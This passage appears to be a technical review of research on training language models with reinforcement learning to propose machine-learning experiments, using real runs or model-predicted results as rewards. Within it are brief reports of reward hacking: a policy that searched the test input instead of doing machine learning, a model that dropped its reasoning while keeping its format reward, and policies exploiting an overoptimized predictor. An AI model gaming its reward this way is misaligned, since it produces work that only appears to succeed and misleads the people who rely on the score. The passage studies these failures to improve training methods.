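Most ideas didn't help. Excluding simple changes of settings, the average idea in the post-training environment scored below the starting program, at 44.5% to 46.5% depending on the ideator. A failed run can also be hard to interpret. For example, Sonnet proposed giving a math model extra reward for answers unlike the others in its group, which closely resembles a published method, but the run scored 19.2%. The cause could be the idea, the size of the bonus or a coding error. A researcher would probably check before giving up, but training an ideator on the score would only make it less likely to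 propose the idea.

### Better on average, no better at its best

Si and colleagues then used the same system to compute the reward for RL. They used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote 256 ideas per round for post-training or 128 for pretraining. Running one round of pretraining ideas in parallel required 1,024 GPUs. An idea without a valid result received a reward of zero.

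The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of post-training ideas, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds of pretraining ideas, but the best idea in each round didn't improve. By the end, 119 of the 128 pretraining ideas were one of two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. One swapped one standard method of rescaling the signals inside the network for another. The other averaged the weights of several recent versions of the model. The policy also reasoned more briefly over time before proposing an idea, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning tended to be complicated and were more likely to fail.

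A policy with a higher average score can still produce a worse best idea. Suppose one policy generates eight safe ideas that each score 0.5, while another generates eight bold ideas, of which seven score 0.3 and one scores 0.9. The safe policy has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.375, but a research team can discard the bold policy's seven failures and use the idea that scored 0.9.

GRPO does strongly reinforce the idea that scored 0.9. When all 16 ideas are in one group, the average score is 0.4375, and the winner is 0.4625 above it, by far the largest gap in the group. But the seven failures are each 0.1375 below the average, or 0.9625 in total. Whatever the bold ideas have in common, such as complicated code, is therefore discouraged about twice as strongly as it is reinforced. The policy will learn to repeat the winning idea if it can reproduce it exactly, but if it can only make another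 bold guess, it will learn to avoid bold guesses.

Giving failed runs a reward of zero made this problem much worse. The starting program for pretraining had a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The best idea from the evolutionary search lowered the loss to 3.141, which gives a reward of 0.318. That idea therefore raised the reward by 0.011 over changing nothing, while a crash lowered it by 0.307. An idea that good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to match the average reward of a harmless change that always runs.

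The rise in the average could even have come entirely from fewer failed runs. If every pretraining idea that ran had only matched the starting program, averages of 0.194 and 0.246 would mean that 63% of ideas ran at first and 80% at the end. A developer could remove some of the pressure toward safe ideas by rewarding only improvement over the starting program, so that a crash, a change that has no effect and a harmful change all earn zero. But when improvements are rare, nearly every idea would earn zero, and the policy would have little to learn from.

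Si and colleagues tried three other remedies in the post-training environment and stopped each early for lack of clear gains. Showing the policy some ideas from the previous round made no significant difference. A bonus for length kept the policy's reasoning long, but the reward didn't rise. A penalty for reusing words from the previous round's ideas kept the wording varied, but the ideas scored no better than in the original run.

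### Rewarding the best of a group

A more direct remedy is to train for the best result instead of the average. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes an objective called max@K, the expected score of the best of *K* ideas:

$$\text{max@}K = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_1,\dots,r_K)\big]$$

It extends pass@k to scores other than pass and fail. Suppose each bold idea has a one in eight chance of scoring 0.9 and otherwise scores 0.3. The best of eight will then average

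$$0.3 + 0.6\,\big(1-(7/8)^8\big) \approx 0.69$$

which beats the 0.5 from safe ideas. With *K* = 3 the figure is 0.498, so the safe policy still wins by a hair. The developer's choice of *K* therefore determines how much risk the policy learns to take, and it should roughly match the number of ideas the team can afford to test.

Training for the maximum is harder than training for the average because the value of one idea depends on the others in its group. One way to assign credit is to give each idea only the amount by which its score exceeds the best of the others. The idea that scored 0.9 then gets 0.6 and the other seven get nothing, so a resource-intensive group of experiments produces one useful signal. *On Advantage Estimates* also warns that some estimators give consistently positive advantages, which can lead training to reinforce poor choices.

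Max@K can also reward luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the idea's true performance. A policy could raise its max@8 by proposing experiments with noisier results, even if its ideas were no better.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses a smoother objective. It continues to train a model while the model works on a particular problem, such as making a GPU program faster. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on the method, writes the objective for a given starting point as

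$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

When *β* is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when *β* is very large, it approaches the maximum. In the example, the bold policy overtakes the safe one once *β* passes about 3.9. The method sets *β* separately for each group, so that the weights are as concentrated as they would be if half the ideas shared the weight equally and the other half got none. For seven scores of 0.3 and one of 0.9, the top idea gets about 63% of the weight and each of the others about 5%.

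The method also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, favoring those that have led to the best single result, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. This makes sense when the only goal is one excellent answer to one problem, but research judgment also has to help with the next problem.

A developer can also divide the work among several policies. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), each policy contributes one answer to the group. On Sudoku puzzles, groups of three, five and eight policies beat a single policy by 6.2, 6.1 and 2.2 points in pass@k. Sudoku answers are easy to check, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether the policies would divide a research problem as usefully.

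*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another reason for variety: the developer may not know the right reward. Its method trains a policy to produce sets of outputs that do well across many possible reward functions. If a team can't tell whether memory or speed will limit its next model, one idea for each is a better set than two ideas for speed. The method is general, but research is a good example of the problem because a score from a small experiment is an uncertain guide to what the team wants.

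### Varied wording, the same method

To protect variety, a developer has to measure the right kind of variety. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose improvements to software, including a commercial recommender system that chooses which products to show shoppers. The models first learned to imitate changes that had worked. The reward for RL then came from a verifier, a model trained on past successes and failures to predict whether a change would help.

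During GRPO, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8%, while measures of variety in the underlying methods changed by 18% to 29%. The policy was describing a few kinds of idea in many different ways. This may explain why penalizing repeated words didn't help Si and colleagues.

More accurate verifiers narrowed the range of ideas further. Zou and colleagues compared three verifiers, which picked the better of two changes 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. The most common kind of method made up 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% of the ideas, respectively. A more accurate verifier rewards the currently best kind of idea more consistently, so the policy converges on it faster. Bad grading therefore isn't the only cause of the lost diversity, and replacing the verifier with real experiments wouldn't prevent it.

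In their remedy, called SPOD, a model first labels each idea with its family of methods. The algorithm then lowers the rewards of ideas from families that usually score well and raises those from families that usually score badly, but exempts each family's best idea in the group from this adjustment. For example, a strong idea for changing the loss function keeps its full reward, while weaker variations on it lose some of theirs.

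Zou and colleagues tested this on a benchmark made from the records of the same pretraining contest that supplied the 2.1-minute entry:

| | After imitation | After GRPO | After SPOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ideas in the largest family | 41.5% | 62.1% | 33.5% |
| At least one of eight ideas in the reference family | 78% | 70% | 91% |

The scores in the second row match 18, 16 and 21 successes out of 23, so the benchmark is probably small. It also checks only whether an idea is of the right kind, not whether it works.

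A coding agent carried out the ideas on the recommender system. The ordinary policy's top idea lowered the loss for 68% of prompts, and SPOD raised this to 69%. The share of prompts with at least one success among the top three ideas rose from 79% to 83%. GPT-5.5 scored 31% and 46% on the same measures, and human experts scored 32% and 49%. Most of the advantage therefore came from learning the system's history, and protecting variety added a little. But any reduction in loss counted as a success, however small, so these figures don't measure whether more variety led to bigger discoveries.

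### Training on machine learning competitions

Data science competitions on the website Kaggle are more clearly defined problems, since the organizers have already chosen the question, the data and the scoring method. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 12 of these competitions. For each one, the model wrote a plan and a program, and the reward was the program's score on the test data.

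Their first problem was that ordinary training favored fast programs. Several machines ran programs at once, and the policy learned from each result as it arrived. In a training period of length *T*, a program that takes time Δ*t* and that the policy writes with probability *π* contributes about

$$n = \frac{\pi T}{\Delta t}$$

results. If the policy is equally likely to write a one-second program and a 100-second program, it learns from the fast one 100 times as often. On one task, the policy settled on a simple statistical model that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored higher. Yang and colleagues weighted each update by the program's running time, which cancels Δ*t*. The policy then found slower and better solutions, but it still drifted toward faster ones.

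The second problem was that almost every early program failed. Yang and colleagues gave a little extra credit for each stage a program reached, such as loading the data or training a model. A separate copy of the original model added the code that reported these stages, because the policy could otherwise have earned credit by printing the messages without doing the work. When the test score was the only reward, one policy skipped machine learning altogether. It was supposed to pick out the words that gave a tweet its mood, but it coded the scoring formula and searched the test input for the best phrase.

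After training, the small model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight of the 11 competitions where Claude had a valid entry. Claude had no valid entry on the twelfth. The small model's average advantage was 22%. But the comparison favors the small model. Yang and colleagues trained it for one to three days on each competition, rewarded it with the test score, and used the same score to pick the best of 128 final programs to report. They had also chosen competitions that the small model could already sometimes complete. So the experiment shows that RL can greatly improve a weak model's performance on a fixed task, but not that the model became a better engineer. They trained a separate policy for each competition and left new competitions to future work.

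Zou and colleagues tested their policies on unfamiliar tasks. Plain GRPO raised the verifier's reward on the training task, but the average reward on other tasks fell slightly. On the unfamiliar part of the contest benchmark, the policy's top idea came from the reference family 50% of the time before RL, 21% after GRPO and 29% after SPOD. But when all eight ideas counted, the rate rose from 71% before RL to 93% after SPOD.

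Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, train a policy to maximize reward per unit of time by penalizing each action for the time it takes. A program that earns 0.5 in one minute then beats one that earns 0.9 in ten. That is reasonable if the agent can spend the other nine minutes earning more. But in research, finding the same small improvement ten times is worth no more than finding it once, so this objective could push the agent further toward quick, safe ideas.

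### What the score leaves out

Si and colleagues didn't test their winning ideas on larger models or other data. Wen and colleagues found that gains on small models don't always carry over to larger ones.

A developer could test each idea at two model sizes and base the reward on the trend. Suppose a change lowers the loss by 0.10 on a small model and by 0.04 on one ten times as large. If the benefit shrinks by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, the change will raise the loss by 0.02 on a model 100 times as large as the first. But this forecast is twice the second result minus the first, so it has about 2.2 times as much random error as either result. The larger run also costs more, and the trend may not continue.

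Random error also matters within a single size. Training programs use random numbers, for instance to set a model's initial weights. The seed determines these numbers, so changing it slightly changes the result. A careful team would rerun the best ideas with new seeds. GRPO can also amplify the noise during RL. When a group contains many near-copies of one idea, their scores differ mostly by chance. GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, so these chance differences produce updates as strong as those from real differences in quality.

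A single score also doesn't measure side effects. The post-training environment measures only math, so a recipe that raised accuracy while damaging the model's ability to follow instructions would earn full reward. This danger is realistic, since Cheng and colleagues found that training on math alone lowered one Qwen model's instruction-following score. A developer can add more tests, but then has to decide how to weigh math against other abilities.

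The choice of score also affects which ideas look promising. Zou and colleagues point out that in recommender systems, changing the loss formula can quickly improve the current metric. Modeling several interests for each shopper may help less at first but more over many rounds of work. Rewarding the next result therefore favors changing the loss formula. But improvements in a score can carry over to results a company cares about. In a live test of the recommender system, the improved version raised the total value of goods sold by 4.86%.

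Some useful experiments don't improve any score. For example, a team might run a careful comparison to find out whether repeated text harms its models, and find no effect. That result might save months of work on a filter, but under an execution reward the proposal would receive no more than an idea that didn't work.

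## Rewarding ideas by predicting the result

Running an experiment for every proposal quickly becomes unaffordable. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimate the cost for a policy that proposes changes to the training of small language models. Training one model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 GPU-hours. An RL run with 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and eight proposals per situation needs

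$$100 \times 32 \times 8 = 25{,}600 \text{ experiments}$$

At 45 GPU-hours each, that comes to about 1.15 million GPU-hours and over $16 million.

The 45 GPU-hours figure comes from one of their larger models. The 300 experiments they ran for comparison averaged about 14 GPU-hours each, which would lower the total to about 360,000 GPU-hours, or $5 million. That is still a lot to pay for a policy that only improves small models, and the cost would rise with model size.

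Their method, LM2LM, replaces most of the experiments with a research world model, a language model that predicts an experiment's result without running it, and uses the prediction as the reward. In their main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicted the results of almost 25,000 proposals for less than $900, or about 4 cents each, while a real run cost about $200. Whether the savings are worthwhile depends on how accurate the predictions are and whether they stay accurate once a policy starts optimizing against them.

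### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues ran an early test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked models which had won on most of the benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 51% without fine-tuning.

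Wen and colleagues describe the 51% as no better than guessing, which may be too harsh. They counted an answer as correct only if the model was right when the ideas were presented in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

The comparison with people covered only 45 pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority was right on 22. The fine-tuned system was right on 29, but the difference could be chance. On 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had implemented for another study, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. Published papers may be easier to predict because a new method is usually published after it has outperformed another method, while a policy's proposals haven't been selected in this way.

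Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also reached 77% in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, using a Qwen model with only 8 billion parameters. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and scored answers in the same strict way. GPT-5 got 61.1%. On leaderboards from other fields, the small model fell to 45.7% and GPT-5 to 46.0%. Those leaderboards included pairs with closer results, which may explain why both scores dropped, but the small model also lost its advantage over GPT-5.

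Mule and colleagues also wanted the model to explain its choices. In one version they used RL alone, with 3 points for naming the right winner, −3 for the wrong one, and up to 1 point for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. Partway through training, the model stopped writing any reasoning but kept earning the format points. When they penalized answers under 600 characters, the model began repeating the same three or four sentences. It still picked the winner 72.7% of the time, so the reward hacking affected only the explanations.

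Another version first learned to imitate written explanations. After RL, it often justified a choice by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. A third version kept its explanations coherent but scored 71.4%, below the 77.1% of the model that gave none. A predictor can therefore be useful for ranking proposals even if researchers can't rely on its stated reasons to learn why a proposal ranked highly.

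### Predicting how much a change will help

Choosing between two ideas doesn't show whether either is worth running. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much improvement a proposed change would bring. They had 2,653 records of real experiments from nine research environments, ranging from pretraining to making a finished model run faster. The experiments had used about 172,000 GPU-hours.

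The measure of accuracy was the rank correlation between the predicted and real order of the changes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With records from the same environment, Opus 5's average correlation across five environments rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five pretraining environments, records from only the other environments raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

In one environment, having records of past results mattered more than the choice of model. The worst of 13 language models scored 0.638 with records, slightly higher than the best model scored without them (0.621). Without records, raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.892.

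Records of past experiments can also mislead. NanoChat, one of the environments, already uses an optimizer called Muon (an optimizer is the rule that turns errors into changes to the model). Variants of Muon had mostly helped in other environments, so a simple method that looks up similar past experiments predicted that one would improve NanoChat by 0.018 bits per byte. This is the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, and lower is better. The variant made NanoChat worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that it would be worse by 0.035.

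Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, went further and trained a model to predict everything a machine learning program would print, including error messages and the final score. The model had 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 497,000 logged programs. On new programs for the same 17 tasks, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models without this training. On three tasks left out of training, the figures were 53.3% and 42.1%.

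Some of the model's accuracy came from learning the typical score for each task. A baseline that predicted only that score came within 5% of the real score on 55.2% of programs, compared with 78.1% for the trained model. The model caught all syntax errors, which are visible in the code, but did worst on programs that ran out of time. Ko and colleagues therefore actually ran a program whenever the model's confidence was low. This cut execution time by 30–40% without a clear loss in the quality of the solutions.

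Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, also used predictions to decide which experiments a research agent should run. The agent's average score on a research benchmark rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could run small pilot experiments first. Using predictions to choose experiments is safer than training on them, because running the experiment exposes a bad idea that the predictor let through. A policy rewarded for a bad idea learns to propose it again.

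### Half the variance

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of current models' unaided predictions. Three models proposed and ran 288 changes to solutions for eight Kaggle competitions. Five models then predicted the new scores from the existing code, its score and the proposed change, without records of earlier experiments.

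Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions, with an R² of 0.49, meaning they accounted for about half of the variance in the results. It predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of ideas. But accuracy varied a great deal between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81.

Under a simple statistical model that Bansal and colleagues use, the idea a predictor ranks highest achieves a fraction √R² of the best idea's advantage over the average idea. For Opus 5.5, this fraction is 70%. It would probably be lower in practice, because they asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, while a research team only tries ideas it hopes will help. If dropping the harmful ideas halved the variance of the results but left the prediction errors as large as before, R² would fall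 to about 0.32 and the fraction to 57%.

All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a change of about 1.2 standard deviations on average. Any sensible forecaster who is unsure will make predictions that vary less than the results, so this pattern isn't by itself a sign of excessive caution.

For a reward, the question runs the other way: when the model predicts a large gain, how large is the real one? The numbers that Bansal and colleagues report are enough to estimate this. The slope of predictions against results and the slope of results against predictions multiply to R², so for Opus 5.5 the second slope is

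$$\frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

An idea that this model predicts will improve the score by one standard deviation therefore improves it by about 0.8 on average. For the other four models, the figure is between 0.62 and 0.72. So the models underestimate the ideas that turn out to matter most and also overestimate the ideas they rate most highly. The overestimates are the harmful errors, because RL pushes a policy toward the highly rated ideas.

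### How LM2LM turns predictions into rewards

In LM2LM, each research situation consists of a small language model to improve, its standard training recipe, and the results of up to eight earlier experiments. One round of training goes like this:

1. The policy, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, reads the situation and writes eight proposals for changing the recipe.
2. GPT-6 Sol reads each proposal together with records of real experiments, 100 of them at first. It predicts the gain, which is the standard recipe's loss minus the changed recipe's loss.
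3. The algorithm divides the prediction by a typical scale for that task and clips it to between −6 and 6.
4. It adds a bonus for unusual kinds of proposal and penalizes invalid or repeated ones.
5. A variant of GRPO updates the policy.

After each of updates 16, 40 and 64, a coding agent runs 31 to 38 of the highest-rated recent proposals as real experiments. The results are added to the records that GPT-6 Sol reads, so its later predictions can change without retraining. Together with the first 100, this makes 200 real experiments.

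Step 3 needs the scale because random variation between runs differs from task to task. Repeated runs of the standard recipe had a standard deviation of 0.0007 bits per byte in one test task and 0.0056 in another, so a gain of 0.005 would be large in the first but indistinguishable from luck in the second. Clipping keeps a single extremely optimistic prediction from dominating an update.

The diversity bonus depends on how many proposals in the group change the same kind of thing. If six proposals adjust the learning rate, one changes the optimizer and one changes the loss function, the bonus raises the last two relative to the other six by about two thirds of a standard deviation of the group's predicted rewards. This can change the order of proposals with similar predictions, but it can't make up for a terrible prediction. An invalid proposal gets −6, and a repeated one gets a point less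 than the worst valid proposal.

Lin and colleagues also don't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a group of near-copies produces only a small update.

Because 100 experiments provide few different histories, Lin and colleagues add the policy's own proposals to the pool of past experiments, with predicted gains in place of real ones. This shortcut seems riskier because the policy then practices choosing a next step based on results that nobody has measured.

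### Large gains, mostly in one family

Lin and colleagues tested the trained policy on 60 situations involving autoregressive models (ordinary language models that write one token after another). For each situation, it wrote four proposals, and they ran all of them. The table gives the average gain in thousandths of a bit per byte:

| Model family | Situations | LM2LM policy | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol with 300 records |
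|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | 7.39 | 5.54 | −1.16 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 67.58 | 20.19 | 29.76 |
| NanoChat | 17 | −1.89 | −1.40 | 0.74 |
| Marin | 2 | 15.15 | 5.85 | 16.56 |
| All | 60 | 17.06 | 6.51 | 6.15 |

The policy's overall average improvement is 2.6 times that of GPT-6 Sol, whose predictions trained the policy, and corresponds to a 1.28% reduction in the standard recipes' loss. Before training, the policy's proposals made models worse by 7.94 on average. Training cut the share of harmful proposals from 70% to 39%. The policy also did better than GPT-6 Sol on diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens over several passes. It improved them by 7.10 hundredths of a nat per token (another unit of prediction error), compared with 1.98 for GPT-6 Sol.

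But Qwen3 accounts for nearly four fifths of the total gain on autoregressive models, although it makes up only a fifth of the situations. Without Qwen3, the LM2LM average is 4.42, compared with at most 3.09 for any other method. The policy beat GPT-6 Sol in 57% of the situations and beat GPT-6 Sol with records in 52%, so its advantage comes from large wins. On NanoChat, it lost to GPT-6 Sol with records in all 17 situations, though no method gained much there. The 60 situations also involve only seven test tasks, two of them from the Qwen3 family.

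Much of the improvement may come from the policy learning when to propose a Muon-like optimizer. During training, the share of OLMo-3 proposals that used one rose from 7% to 78%. In the tests, this change helped in 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals that included it and in all of the Qwen3 ones. On NanoChat, which already had Muon, the policy learned to leave it out. Knowing when a popular technique applies is part of research judgment, but a narrower skill than the average suggests.

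Training improved the average proposal and also raised the best of four from 11.39 to 23.40, whereas the policy that Si and colleagues trained on executed experiments improved only on average. The comparison is loose, because the best of four is much easier to improve than the best of the 128 or 256 ideas in their rounds.

Lin and colleagues then repeated the training with the Qwen3 experiments removed from both the policy's training data and the predictor's records. The new policy averaged 53.72 on the 12 Qwen3 situations, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records from the other families. So the skill carried over to a family that the policy hadn't trained on. But the Qwen3 models in this study use the same training text and evaluation as the OLMo-3 models, whose experiments stayed in the training data. Qwen3 is also the family with the most room for improvement, and the only one for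 which Lin and colleagues report this test.

### Training without corrections

In the most informative experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a second policy without real runs during training, so its predictor had only its first 100 records throughout. At several points, they ran proposals from both policies on the autoregressive test situations and checked how often each predictor ranked two proposals correctly.

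At update 16, the fixed predictor was right on 72% of pairs. By update 128, it was right on 37%, below the 50% expected from chance. The corrected predictor's accuracy never fell below 61%.

A predictor can do worse than chance because RL changes which proposals the predictor has to compare. Suppose it correctly rates nine bad changes low and wrongly rates a tenth bad change high. At first the policy proposes all ten, and the predictor gets most comparisons right. With training, the policy stops proposing the nine and proposes the tenth more often. Most of the remaining comparisons are between the tenth and better proposals, and the predictor gets those wrong. Gao and colleagues studied this kind of overoptimization in reward models.

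In one case, the change was to the number of tokens that NanoChat processes before each update. The first records had no example of this change, and GPT-6 Sol predicted a reward of about 1 for it, but the real value on test situations was about −1.5. Early on, about 30% of each policy's NanoChat training proposals included the change. Without corrections, the share reached 79% by update 64. With corrections, the first batch of real runs included seven examples of the change, five of which made the model worse. GPT-6 Sol's prediction fell to −1.66, and by update 64 the share had fallen to 8%.

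The two policies had diverged by the end, so their predictors were judging different proposals. To test whether this explained the difference in accuracy, Lin and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol rate the same proposals with the old and the updated records. At update 96, it ordered 46% of pairs correctly with the old records and 61% with the updated ones, so the difference comes from the records.

The effect on the final policy was smaller. When the fixed predictor had 200 records, so that both methods used the same number of real runs, the policy's average gain at update 96 was 14.76, compared with 17.06 with corrections. A good set of records collected in advance therefore provided most of the benefit over GPT-6 Sol. Corrections probably matter more the longer training continues, since the fixed predictor's accuracy was still falling at update 128.

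The developer's choice of which proposals to run also matters. Correcting the predictor with randomly chosen proposals gave an average of only 10.84. One reason was a single misleading result. A change to OLMo-3's attention mechanism happened to improve one training task by 1.43%, and GPT-6 Sol began to rate it highly elsewhere. The change eventually appeared in 53% of the policy's proposals for OLMo-3 test situations, where it made the models worse on average. Each record has a lot of influence because there are so few, and the developer runs each selected proposal only once.

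Running the highest-rated proposals corrects overestimates but does little for good ideas that the predictor underrates. Those ideas are seldom run, and RL makes the policy less likely to propose them. Correcting overestimates is probably the right priority, because false positives caused the lasting damage in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. The good ideas lost this way are mostly unconventional ones, which the predictor has the least evidence about.

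Lin and colleagues found that, even with corrections, 30% to 36% of the proposals that training reinforced were worse than their group's average at updates 16, 64 and 128. RL can learn from a reward this noisy only if the errors don't keep favoring the same kind of proposal.

### Another way to correct the predictor

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, keep the real experiments running throughout training. For about 10% of the groups, they obtain both predicted and real scores. They divide the predictor's error into a bias, which survives averaging, and random noise:

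$$\text{predicted score} = \text{real score} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that smaller updates can reduce the harm from noise, but that neither smaller updates nor longer training removes the harm from bias. To reduce the bias, they fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones and refit it as new results arrive. They report that their method trains agents three to four times as fast as RL on real execution, with better final performance.

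The curve can only rise or stay level, so it can shrink an exaggerated prediction but cannot reverse the order of two proposals. It would not have fixed the NanoChat error, where the predictor ranked the worse option higher. Adding the real result to the records did fix it, because GPT-6 Sol could then lower its rating of that particular change.

Yang and colleagues also give the real groups extra weight, equal to 1 plus the predictor's current squared error divided by its squared error at the end of a warm-up period. This weight is 2 when the warm-up ends, so the 10% of groups with real scores make up about 18% of the total weight. They would make up half only if the squared error grew eightfold. This formula moves the method toward ordinary RL when the predictor gets worse, but not when it was equally bad from the start, although Yang and colleagues say that the method falls back toward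 ordinary RL when results are unpredictable.

The study supports the general idea of training on predictions, using a different correction and different tasks. It isn't an independent replication, because both teams include Amazon researchers and the papers share an author. Bansal and colleagues, who work elsewhere, are more cautious. They conclude that predictions can already help decide which ideas to run first but can't yet replace the experiments.

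### How much judgment the policy learned

LM2LM trains a policy to choose what to try next given a recipe and some results, a decision that researchers make constantly. But people had already made most of the related choices. They had built a library of possible changes, with 40 entries for autoregressive models, and listed the settings that each change allows. The policy could combine several changes and sometimes suggest new variants, but it couldn't alter the model's size, training data, computing budget or scoring method. Because the data was fixed, a team couldn't have used this policy to investigate whether repeated text was harming its models.

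The policy also proposes one experiment at a time, and Lin and colleagues say they haven't tested it on whole research campaigns. It never has to decide whether a line of work is finished or whether a surprising result is a bug. The test models had between 115 and 486 million parameters, and nobody tried the winning recipes on larger models, where the gains may shrink.

It is also unclear how much of the result required RL. A smaller model trained with GPT-6 Sol's predictions as the reward outperformed GPT-6 Sol on average, so GPT-6 Sol was a much better judge of proposals than its own proposals would suggest. A simpler method would be to have GPT-6 Sol write many proposals, predict the gain from each and submit the four with the highest predictions. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of selection works well when the predictor has relevant records. Lin and colleagues didn't compare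 the policy with this method, with human researchers or with a conventional automatic search over the same settings.
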